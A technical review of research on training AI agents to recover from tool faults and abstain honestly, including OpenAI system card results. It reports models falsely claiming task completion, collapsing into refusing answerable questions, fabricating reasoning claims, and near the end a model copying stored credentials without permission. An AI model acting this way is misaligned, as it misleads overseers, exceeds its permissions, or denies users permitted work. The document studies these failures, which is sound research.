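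The researchers acknowledge that the faults are much more frequent than most agents would meet in practice. When they reduced the chance of a fault from 40% to 5% per call, the model with RL and notes passed 62.2% of the held-out tasks and the untrained model 53.2%, a gap of 9 points instead of 22.

*Agent-Reflex* (2026) uses more realistic training faults, drawn from real tool errors. Its researchers ran agents on nine public benchmarks and recorded 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 (about 14%) were errors. They sorted the errors into eight families and inserted them at random during training, with enough examples of the rare families for the model to learn from. But a collection of error messages contains only explicit faults, so this method can't supply realistic silent ones.

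### Results in other domains

The Amazon researchers also tested the retail-trained model on airline bookings, general function calling and telecom support:

| Success under faults (%) | Tasks | Untrained | RL on retail | Notes for the new domain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 584 | 30.7 | 33.4 | 36.6 | 39.7 |
| Function calling | 200 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 21.9 |

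The gains from RL alone are small, at about 16 extra tasks in the airline test, 3 in function calling and 1 in telecom. It is mildly encouraging that all three are positive, but only the airline gain is large enough to be of much interest. The telecom test had little room for improvement because the untrained model completed only 21.1% of those tasks even with working tools.

### A reward that pays nothing for stopping

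The *Bench2Robust* reward has one rule for completed tasks and another for incomplete ones:

$$R = \begin{cases} e \cdot p & \text{if the agent completes the task} \\[4pt] 0.3 \cdot \dfrac{\text{required actions completed}}{\text{all required actions}} \cdot p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The efficiency factor $e$ is 1 for up to 12 turns and falls by 0.02 for each extra turn, to a minimum of 0.3. The repetition factor $p$ is normally 1, but falls to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it does so four or more times.

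If a customer wants an address change, an exchange and a cancellation, an agent that completes all three in 17 turns earns 0.9, while one that completes only two earns 0.2. Agents get partial credit because, without it, all attempts at the same task would earn the same reward on 38% of the training tasks, leaving no difference in reward for RL to learn from.

When nothing works, this formula has the same weakness as a success-only reward. For the same share of required actions, an agent earns the same reward whether it claims that everything is done, reports the failure, or passes the case to a person. The repetition factor only discourages endless retrying.

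The researchers deliberately gave no reward for stopping, because they worried it would teach the model to stop too early. During training, the share of attempts in which the agent transferred the customer rose from 23.7% before the model was given impossible tasks to 33.3% afterwards. But this figure doesn't separate justified transfers from unjustified ones, and the notes in the prompt told the agent when to transfer. The final tests left out impossible tasks because the benchmark can't give credit for stopping. *Bench2Robust* is therefore evidence of learned recovery but not of learned abstention, as its researchers say.

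To prevent repetition, the researchers also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds as the repetition rate climbed above 80%.

### Giving every attempt the same faults

Random faults can also mislead the training algorithm. Suppose two attempts at the same task are equally sensible, but one meets three faults and the other meets none. GRPO will probably reward the attempt without faults and penalise the other. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) tested a simple remedy, giving every attempt in a group the same faults.

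Sakib ties each fault to a tool, the record it is used on and the number of times the agent has tried that combination, rather than to the sequence of calls, because agents take different routes through a task. If the first attempt to read a particular order fails for one agent, it fails for every agent in the group, whenever they make it.

To see what this changes, divide the variation in rewards into a part due to the faults, $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$, and everything else, $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$. The second part includes differences in how well the agent handles a given fault. The difference between two attempts' rewards then has these variances:

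$$\text{separate faults: } 2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}}), \qquad \text{shared faults: } 2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$$

Sharing the faults removes the variation due to luck. In Sakib's environment, luck accounted for 33% to 38% of the variation before training and 44% to 53% afterwards, so a large part of each comparison did not depend on what the agent did.

Giving every attempt the same faults makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't guarantee better training. The attempts more often all succeed or all fail, which gives GRPO no training signal from that group. This happened in 52% to 54% of groups with shared faults, compared with about 13% with separate faults. Sakib also constructs a simple case in which sharing the randomness makes reward comparisons more precise but the updates more erratic.

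Sakib also proves that sharing faults doesn't bias a basic form of the update. The model can't influence which faults it is given, so raising or lowering the scores of all the attempts that face the same faults has no effect on average. In the dispute about pooling, the same reasoning suggests that the extra term in a pooled group, which favours clean attempts over noisy ones, mostly cancels out over many groups but adds random variation. The proof doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the reasoning holds only approximately for GRPO.

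The experiment used a 2-billion-parameter model and a simulated back office with 13 tools for handling orders, refunds and customer requests. A quarter of eligible tool calls met one of five faults: a temporary error, a rate limit, a lasting outage, outdated data or a truncated list. Sakib trained three models with shared faults and three with separate faults, and two more with working tools for reference:

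| Training | Working tools (%) | Trained faults (%) | Held-out faults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working tools only | 89.9 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Separate faults | 86.5 | 61.8 | 77.2 |
| Shared faults | 87.8 | 66.8 | 79.5 |

On the faults used in training, success averaged 5.1 points higher with shared faults than with separate ones. All three pairs of runs favoured sharing, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. Sakib had also set a criterion in advance, based on success throughout training. It required an average advantage of at least 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, with every pair favouring sharing. The average was 0.037 (95% interval −0.004 to +0.078), but one pair came out at −0.002, so the result missed the criterion. Sharing faults may well help, but three pairs of runs are too few to be confident.

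These models improved even though every attempt could contain faults and the fault rate was much higher than the one that disrupted Wu and colleagues' training. The safe amount of noise therefore probably depends on the tasks and the model. However, Sakib's fault-trained models scored 2 to 3 points lower when the tools worked, a drop that doesn't appear in the NoisyAgent or LongCat results.

The held-out test used two faults that never appeared in training: a tool that makes a change but reports a timeout, and data with a missing field. Compared with training on working tools, training with separate faults gained 5.4 points on familiar faults but only 0.2 on the new ones. Training with shared faults gained 10.4 and 2.5 points, respectively. With so few runs, even the 2.5-point gain could be chance.

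The false timeout is a particularly useful test because fault training encourages retrying, which can do harm here. An agent should usually retry after a temporary error, but if a refund has already gone through, retrying could pay the customer twice. The agent should first check whether the refund appears on the order. *Bench2Robust* can't teach this distinction because in its simulation a call that times out has never taken effect, so a retry is always safe.

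## How can a model be rewarded for stopping when it is likely to fail?

The *Bench2Robust* reward gives an agent the same score for an honest stop as for a false claim of success. A developer can change that by rewarding a safe fallback more than an error but less than a success. However, several research groups found that models trained on such a reward can learn to stop on almost every task, including tasks they could have completed. GracefulRL, which Arora and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps the same three outcomes but changes the training objective to make this less likely.

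### A reward with three outcomes

Arora and colleagues sort every attempt into one of three outcomes and reward it accordingly:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{success} \\ c & \text{fallback} \\ 0 & \text{error} \end{cases} \qquad 0 < c < 1$$

Suppose the agent with the truncated sales file has a probability $p$ of finding the true total. An attempt has an expected reward of $p$, while reporting the gap always earns $c$, so attempting is better only when $p$ is greater than $c$. If $c$ is 0.5, the agent should report the gap rather than make a guess with a 5% chance of passing, but it should still try if it has a 90% chance of recovering the missing months.

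Many researchers instead use the kind of scoring Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. This scoring favours the same choices when $c = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a penalty of $\lambda = 4$ corresponds to $c = 0.8$.

The rule is older than language models. Chow derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) describes it as abstaining when the expected cost of predicting exceeds the cost of rejecting. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that rejecting must cost more than a correct prediction and less than a wrong one, which is why $c$ lies between 0 and 1.

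Following the rule only requires determining whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

Telling a model that wrong answers lose points may not be enough to make it abstain when it should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even where abstaining would have scored better.

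### How a model ends up always stopping

Chow's rule applies when a system's chances of success are fixed, but in RL they change as the model learns. Suppose a model starts out solving 20% of its tasks and $c$ is 0.4. Falling back earns more than a typical attempt, so training reinforces it. The model then attempts fewer tasks and gets less practice at them. If practice would have raised its success rate to 70%, the model would eventually have earned more by attempting the tasks than by always falling back.

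The model may then get stuck in this state. Ordinary RL maximises the expected reward, $P(\text{success}) + c\,P(\text{fallback})$, by following its gradient, the direction and size of the change to the model that would raise the reward fastest. Arora and colleagues prove that as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left for the other two. When a model goes from falling back 99% of the time to 99.9%, the upper limit on its gradient falls to a tenth of what it was. In GRPO, a group in which all eight attempts fall back gives no signal.

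Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, independently reached a similar result and showed that a model can stop answering questions it is still able to get right. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 new questions of the easier kind, the median probability that the model would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

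The hard questions caused this. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from those questions alone, the median stayed at 1.000. The model had learned a general habit of refusing, which spread to questions it could answer. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original behaviour didn't help, because its effect weakens along with the reward gradient. A larger 7-billion-parameter model collapsed as quickly and took more than 6,000 updates to recover.

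GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight attempts abstain and one answers wrongly, the wrong answer's advantage is about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. If the one answer is right, its advantage is about +2.65. Once answers become this rare, the model is effectively training with a confidence threshold of 0.5, whatever penalty the developer chose.

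### Collapse is common but not inevitable

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different penalties for wrong answers and found that a narrow range of penalties made it abstain selectively. At 80% of a critical penalty, the model abstained on 3% of held-out problems, compared with 2% before training. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had originally solved in all eight tries. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times in eight, and on 1% of the rest.

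*KARL* (2026) also reports collapse, using a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstaining and −1 for errors. But Che and colleagues point out that other projects reduced false answers with the same reward without runaway refusal. They suggest that in those projects' training data, answering every question may not have lost points on average.

Mohamadi and colleagues had more success with the ordinary three-outcome reward. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether.

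Some methods try to prevent collapse by adjusting the reward or the advantages. *TIAR* gives a higher reward for abstaining on harder questions. Abstaining earns 1 when every attempted answer in the group is wrong, and 0 when half are right. *UCPO* calculates advantages separately for attempts that answer and attempts that express uncertainty, and changes the reward for uncertainty as the model improves. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) addresses a different part of the problem by letting the model stop partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward.

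### What GracefulRL maximises

GracefulRL replaces the expected reward with another objective:

$$J = (1-c)\,\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\bigl(1 - P(\text{error})\bigr)$$

The first term favours success, and the second favours avoiding errors, whether by succeeding or by falling back. If $c$ is 0, only success counts, and as $c$ approaches 1, falling back counts nearly as much as success.

The logarithms give more weight to changes in rare outcomes. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds as much to the first term as raising it from 40% to 80%. This offsets the shrinking gradient, so training still pushes a model strongly towards success even when it almost always falls back. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient doesn't vanish when a model is close to always falling back or always making errors, provided that some change to the model could still move it towards a better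 outcome.

The new objective keeps the threshold at $c$ but treats tasks below it differently. Suppose a model succeeds with a fixed probability $q$, above zero, whenever it attempts a task, and can choose how often to attempt it. If $a$ is the share of tries in which it makes an attempt, then $P(\text{success}) = aq$ and $P(\text{error}) = a(1-q)$. The value of $a$ that maximises $J$ is

$$a = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-c}{1-q}\right)$$

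When $q$ is at least $c$, the model should always attempt the task, just as it should under the ordinary reward. When $q$ is lower, the model should never try under the ordinary reward, but under GracefulRL it should try just often enough to keep the error rate at $1-c$. With a $c$ of 0.8 and a 10% chance of success, it should attempt the task about 22% of the time, which leads to some avoidable errors but lets it keep practising.

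### Eight attempts at one task

The true probabilities are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them from a group of attempts. If $N_S$ attempts succeed and $N_F$ fall back, each attempt gets a weight:

$$w = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-c}{N_S} + \dfrac{c}{N_S+N_F} & \text{success} \\[8pt] \dfrac{c}{N_S+N_F} & \text{fallback} \\[8pt] 0 & \text{error} \end{cases}$$

The attempt's advantage is its weight minus the group's average weight. Take eight attempts at one task, with $c$ at 0.5, of which one succeeds, three fall back and four end in error:

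| Outcome | Attempts | Reward | Ordinary advantage | GracefulRL weight | GracefulRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1 | +0.69 | 0.625 | +0.5 |
| Fallback | 3 | 0.5 | +0.19 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Error | 4 | 0 | −0.31 | 0 | −0.125 |

The ordinary advantage here is the reward minus the group's average of 0.3125, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The four errors bring the average below the fallback reward of 0.5, so ordinary training reinforces all three fallbacks as well as the success, while GracefulRL reinforces only the success.

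GracefulRL still teaches fallback when errors are more frequent. If at least one attempt succeeds, fallback gets a positive advantage only when errors make up more than $1-c$ of the group. With one success, one fallback and six errors, the fallback's advantage would be +0.125. If no attempt succeeds, the algorithm reinforces fallback over error, which is the right behavior to teach for a task the model can't do.

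In practice, Arora and colleagues add a small constant to the denominators, because dividing by very small counts makes the updates erratic. The constant was 1 in their mathematics experiments. Using it in the example would change the advantages to about +0.27, +0.02 and −0.08, so fallback would be slightly reinforced after all.

A more serious gap between the theory and the algorithm is that the proof uses the true probabilities, while the algorithm estimates them from a few attempts. If all eight attempts in a group are fallbacks, the group still gives no training signal, as in GRPO. GracefulRL therefore needs groups large enough to contain an occasional success.

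### A maze with an easy way out

Arora and colleagues first tested the method on mazes, using a neural network with 4 million parameters that isn't a language model. The network succeeds if it reaches the goal within 50 steps. It can instead take a clear passage to a safe square, which counts as fallback. Hitting a wall or running out of steps is an error. Every maze has a route to the goal, so a network that always chooses the safe square is giving up on solvable mazes.

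With $c$ at 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO, a related algorithm, reached 100% fallback within a few updates. RLOO collapsed at every value of $c$ from 0.3 upwards. At 0.1, it almost entirely stopped using the safe square and kept making errors. It retained some of both behaviours only at 0.2, close to the network's initial success rate, and its progress soon levelled off. Rewarding the network for more varied actions didn't prevent the collapse.

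With GracefulRL, the network learned to do both across a range of values. After 20,000 updates, GracefulRL produced more successes and fewer errors than two stronger alternatives, one of which continually adjusted the fallback reward to match the network's current success rate. Group size also mattered, as the problem with all-fallback groups would suggest. In a shorter test with $c$ at 0.8, the network collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per group, but with 64 it still reached the goal in some mazes.

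### Mathematics problems

The researchers then trained two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The models could answer "I don't know", which counted as fallback. Each model learned five levels of caution at once, with values of $c$ from 0 to 0.8, and each problem came with an instruction matching its level. The instruction at 0 was to always attempt an answer, even when unsure, and at 0.8 it was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

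On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% at the least cautious setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only about 3 percentage points. If the model always gave an answer at the least cautious setting, the share of its answers that were right rose from about 21% to about 67%, and at the most cautious setting it left roughly 73% of the problems unanswered, nearly all of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

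The ordinary methods failed by making models abstain either always or almost never. With $c$ at 0.4, RLOO taught the smaller model to abstain on every training problem, while GracefulRL reached 21% success and 58% abstention. With the fallback reward adjusted to the current success rate, the larger model's abstention rate first rose to about 30%, then dropped below 0.5%, and errors reached about 57% of attempts.

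One model covering several levels of caution would be convenient for developers, but Mohamadi and colleagues had less success training one than Arora and colleagues did. They gave their model the penalty as a number, and its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. Arora and colleagues used instructions in words, a different algorithm and harder test problems, so it isn't clear which of these explains the gap in results.

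The trained model often explained in its reasoning why it was stopping. In one example, it noticed that an equation required whole numbers to multiply to 5/3, concluded that it had probably made a mistake, and abstained. But the reward depends only on the final outcome, so it doesn't make the reasoning honest. In another example, the model wrote that it had found a rule "upon researching", although it had no way to look anything up. It then abstained, but users shown its reasoning would still see the fabricated claim.

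Arora and colleagues also tested the larger model on AbstentionBench, the collection of unanswerable questions from many subjects. The model's average F1 score rose from 0.472 when $c$ was 0.2 to 0.677 when $c$ was 0.8. A general instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590.

This is weak evidence that the judgement carries over, because always abstaining would score about 0.62 on the pooled prompts. The researchers also detected abstentions differently for the two models, searching for the trained model's exact abstention phrase but using a language model to judge the other model's answers. However, GracefulRL teaches a model to abstain on questions that are too hard for it, and the benchmark counts this as a mistake when the question is answerable, which may have lowered the trained model's score.

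### Minesweeper

In the third experiment, the model had to decide repeatedly whether to act, and some actions could not be undone. A 4-billion-parameter model played Minesweeper on a 6 × 6 board with six mines, revealing one cell per turn. It succeeded if it uncovered all 30 safe cells. Hitting a mine or making an invalid move was an error, and reaching the turn limit without either was a fallback. Every board could be solved without guessing.

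The model trained on puzzles with 8 turns. The researchers then tested it on 500 new puzzles with 12:

| Training | $c$ | Success (%) | Error (%) | Fallback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only reward | 0 | 67.4 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 20.6 |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4 | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6 | 5.6 | 20.8 |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

With $c$ at 0.5, GracefulRL raised success by 10 points and cut errors by almost two-thirds. Arora and colleagues suggest that playing safely keeps the model in positions from which it can still finish. The timing of the errors fits this explanation. Errors stayed rare until the end with $c$ at 0.5, but with the success-only reward they became much more frequent late in the game, when a player running out of turns has nothing to lose by gambling.

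The table appears to reflect one training run for each value of $c$. Success was slightly lower at $c = 0.25$ than with no fallback reward. The 10-point gain is too large to come from the choice of 500 puzzles, but chance differences between training runs could explain part of it.

Falling back is also unusually easy in this game. The model can waste its remaining turns by revealing a cell that is already visible. This carries no risk, but it doesn't tell anyone that the model has given up.

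### Training confidence and setting a threshold later

A developer can also train a model to estimate its chance of being right and decide separately when to accept its answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method of this kind called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model always gives an answer and then states its confidence, $q$, as a number from 0 to 1. Its reward is

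$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence $q$ equal to $p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. For the 5% guess at the year's revenue, that is 0.0025, compared with about −0.72 if the model claims 90% confidence. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model gains nothing by choosing an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

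Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They measured calibration by the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| Test | Measure | Ordinary RL | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
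| Same kind of question | Accuracy (%) | 63.0 | 62.1 |
| | Calibration gap | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | Accuracy (%) | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| | Calibration gap | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the gap on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On other datasets, it halved the gap to 0.21, which is still large for a developer who wants to rely on a confidence threshold. If a model is overconfident by that much, it may be right only about 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

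Confidence scores are more flexible than a trained fallback because the developer can choose the threshold after training and set it higher for a medical question than for a quiz. Che and colleagues also recommend this approach because a model that must always answer during training can't learn to always abstain. Their version raised both accuracy and the share of questions answered, although they read the confidence from the model's internal state instead of asking the model to state it.

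Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with RLCR by applying a range of thresholds to RLCR's confidence scores. GracefulRL achieved more successes with fewer errors at both model sizes. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise found that their three-outcome reward outperformed a version of RLCR whenever errors carried a penalty, and matched it when they didn't.

However, RLCR seems to have trained poorly in Arora and colleagues' experiments. For one combination of model and dataset, the trained model produced only three confidence values (0, 0.1 and 0.2), so a threshold could separate its answers only coarsely. With the larger model, accuracy on AIME peaked about 400 updates into training and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving.

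The formula suggests a reason. Since the expected reward is $p^2$, raising a problem's chance of success from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19. Training therefore gives little reward for improving on the hardest problems. For this reason, Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration. Arora and colleagues suggest combining calibration with an objective like their own. Neither group compared its method with the other's, so it is unknown whether a better-trained confidence score would match GracefulRL.

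For agents, a single confidence score can also come too late. It arrives with the final answer, when the agent may already have changed a database or, in Minesweeper, hit a mine. GracefulRL rewards the outcome of the whole attempt, so the model can learn to stop before a risky step.

### Defining a fallback and choosing its value

The largest language model Arora and colleagues trained had 4 billion parameters, and they lacked the computing power to study coding agents or long tasks. Long tasks could be especially difficult for GracefulRL if successes are so rare that most groups contain none.

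Designers must also define a fallback that a program can check. In the mathematics experiments, this was a fixed phrase. For an agent that edits files, the checker might have to confirm that the agent restored the original versions and told the user so. If the checker relies only on the agent's report, the agent can earn $c$ by falsely claiming to have undone its changes.

Choosing $c$ requires a judgement about harm. A developer who thinks that one wrong revenue figure cancels out the benefit of four right ones should set $c$ to 0.8. Many harms are harder to compare. Franc and colleagues note that the penalty for abstaining is difficult to define when it is measured in different units from the penalty for an error, such as a user's time and a patient's health. They show that a developer can instead set a maximum error rate for the answers a system gives, or a minimum share of cases it must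 answer. In both cases, they find that the best strategy is still to abstain above some level of risk.

The right value of $c$ also depends on what happens after the model stops. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each logic puzzle along a chain of five models, from the most cautious to one that always answers, and accepted the first answer. The chain got 88.1% of puzzles right, compared with 84% for the last model alone, and used an average of 2.2 models per puzzle. Stopping does little harm when another model or a person can take over, so a high $c$ makes sense then. If neither is available, the same caution may leave the user without an answer.

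## What happened when OpenAI trained a deployed model on impossible tasks?

Before the small-scale GracefulRL experiments, OpenAI used a related method on GPT-5, a commercial model it released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the model, the company trained GPT-5 to "fail gracefully" on tasks it cannot solve. GPT-5 made far fewer false claims than its predecessor, o3, in tests that resembled this training. GPT-5.2 lost some of these gains, but the GPT-6 models of September 2026 did better than their immediate predecessors on two similar tests.

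### Three kinds of impossible task

OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. For example, o3 sometimes said it had finished tasks that it hadn't. OpenAI thinks models can learn to do this during RL, because a response that tricks the grader earns a high reward.

To discourage it, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible. It rewarded the model for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. The tasks came from three settings in which earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive:

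- Coding tasks with an obstacle the agent cannot remove, such as missing network access or a job far too large to finish.
- Questions that require a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes.
- Requests with something important removed, such as a question about an image without the image.

OpenAI created the obstacles, so it knew that any claim of complete success was false. It could therefore reward an honest admission above an invented result, which a reward based only on success can't do. However, the tool faults that OpenAI describes appear to be explicit. None resembles the truncated sales file, and agents in RetryRealistic fabricated most often on that kind of fault.

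OpenAI did not publish the size of the reward, how it judged whether an admission was honest, or the share of training tasks that were solvable. These details matter because some smaller models trained to abstain stopped attempting tasks they could do. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5 answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, so it abstained on about 5%. o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% wrongly, so it almost never abstained. GPT-5 clearly hadn't learned to refuse everything, but SimpleQA doesn't test whether it gives up too early on long coding tasks.

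### Results against o3

OpenAI compared o3 and GPT-5 on four tests. The missing-image test uses CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. For AbstentionBench, OpenAI reports recall of 0.44 for o3 and 0.53 for GPT-5. The table instead shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model failed to abstain, so that lower is better in every row.

| Failure measured | o3 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
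|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive response, coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 | 64 |
| Deceptive response, broken browsing tools | 61 | 11 | 82 |
| Deceptive response, missing images | 87 | 9 | 90 |
| No abstention, AbstentionBench | 56 | 47 | 16 |

OpenAI also sorted the coding tasks by type of obstacle. GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of the 11 types, and more likely to acknowledge that it could not solve the task.

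The largest improvements by far came on the first three tests, which closely resemble the three training settings. AbstentionBench covers a much wider range of unanswerable questions, and GPT-5 still failed to abstain almost half the time. This pattern would be expected if the model had mainly learned to handle the situations it practised. But the last row also uses a different measure, since a model can answer an unanswerable question without misrepresenting anything it did.

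The comparison with o3 is also not a controlled test of the training, which would require two copies of GPT-5, one trained on the impossible tasks and one not. OpenAI reports no such comparison. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. For example, OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to make fewer factual errors, and on typical ChatGPT requests with browsing, the share of its factual claims that contained an error was 65% lower than o3's. This broader work may explain some of the improvement on impossible tasks. The failure training probably contributed too, since the reductions for broken tools and missing images are even larger and occur in exactly the situations it targeted.

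GPT-5 did less well in an outside test, ImpossibleBench, where it cheated slightly more often than o3 on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because ImpossibleBench counts shortcuts whether or not the agent discloses them, while OpenAI counts misleading responses. GPT-5 may therefore be more honest than o3 about its work but no less likely to cheat.

The definition of deception can affect its measured rate more than the choice of model does. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, describes adopting a stricter definition for one test, an impossible coding task. Under that definition, the measured rate of deceptive behaviour fell from 57% to 2.1%.

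### Estimates from real conversations

OpenAI also looked for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. A monitor read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5.

On an internal set of labelled conversations, the monitor had an estimated precision of 81% and recall of 84%. The recall may hold for real conversations, but precision falls as deception becomes rarer. If 1.3% of GPT-5's real responses were deceptive and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 2.1% of all responses, which matches OpenAI's figure. Only about half of those flags would be correct. With the same error rates, o3's true deception rate would be about 4.6%. The comparison between the models is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

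The flagged responses included many kinds of deception, some minor. GPT-5 had a lower rate in every category but one. It more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required citations, although in many of these cases it had no relevant source to cite.

### When the prompt allows only a number

Four months later, OpenAI ran similar tests on the next two models in the series. These are the rates of deception in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025):

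| Test | GPT-5.1 (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1 | 54.0 |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6 | 25.6 |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7 | 1.6 |

When the prompt set a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 tried to answer 88.8% of the questions about missing images, which is about as bad as o3's 87%. An honest reply breaks such an instruction, because no integer means "there is no image". OpenAI concludes that the model prioritized following the format over abstaining. The models in Failure-Transparent Agents did something similar when users forced them to choose.

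The format explains only part of the decline. GPT-5.1 did equally well under both formats, so a strict format doesn't have to cause fabrication, and GPT-5.2 was 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 even under the lenient format. GPT-5's 9% on the earlier version of this test is not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted deceptive responses in that version and any attempt to answer in this one.

This is a practical problem for developers, who often require a fixed format so that another program can read the output. That program may then receive a made-up integer with no warning that it is made up. Developers may be able to reduce the risk by permitting a value that signals failure, for instance "output an integer, or NONE if there is no image", much as Sethi and colleagues did with their retrieval-status line.

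The coding result may be less serious. In some of these tasks the request didn't match the existing code, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI calls this "arguably benign" because the model made a real attempt and didn't simply claim success. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the 8-point increase came from such cases.

Deception in real traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6% over the same period. GPT-5.1's rate may have been unusually high because it was the first model to habitually use a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Ordinary conversations probably rarely combine missing images with strict formats, so a developer who watched only the average rate would have missed the problem.

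### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI changed its tests over the following months, so the later results don't form a continuous series. It also began to train agents in another kind of fallback. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training them to undo their own edits after a long session while leaving the user's work intact. GPT-5.4 did this much better than earlier models, and GPT-5.5 did better still.

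OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2 on a benchmark of health conversations, and lists this as a weakness when information may be missing. If a dog owner forgets to mention the animal's weight, for example, the model needs to ask for it.

GPT-5.5 did worse on an outside test with an impossible coding task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research found the model lied about completing the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. It did not act deceptively on any of Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour. The increase comes from a single test, but that test directly measures whether a model admits that it has failed.

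OpenAI forecast that its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would do better in ordinary conversations. Its researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But when the researchers used this method to estimate GPT-5.5's own rates, which they already knew, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulated models should cancel some of that error.

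Results from long coding and research tasks were worse. Inside OpenAI, Sol took serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates remained low. In one case, it changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it knew this was untrue. In another, a job could not read its cloud files, and the model recovered from this explicit fault by searching for stored login credentials and copying them to another machine without the user's permission. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible.

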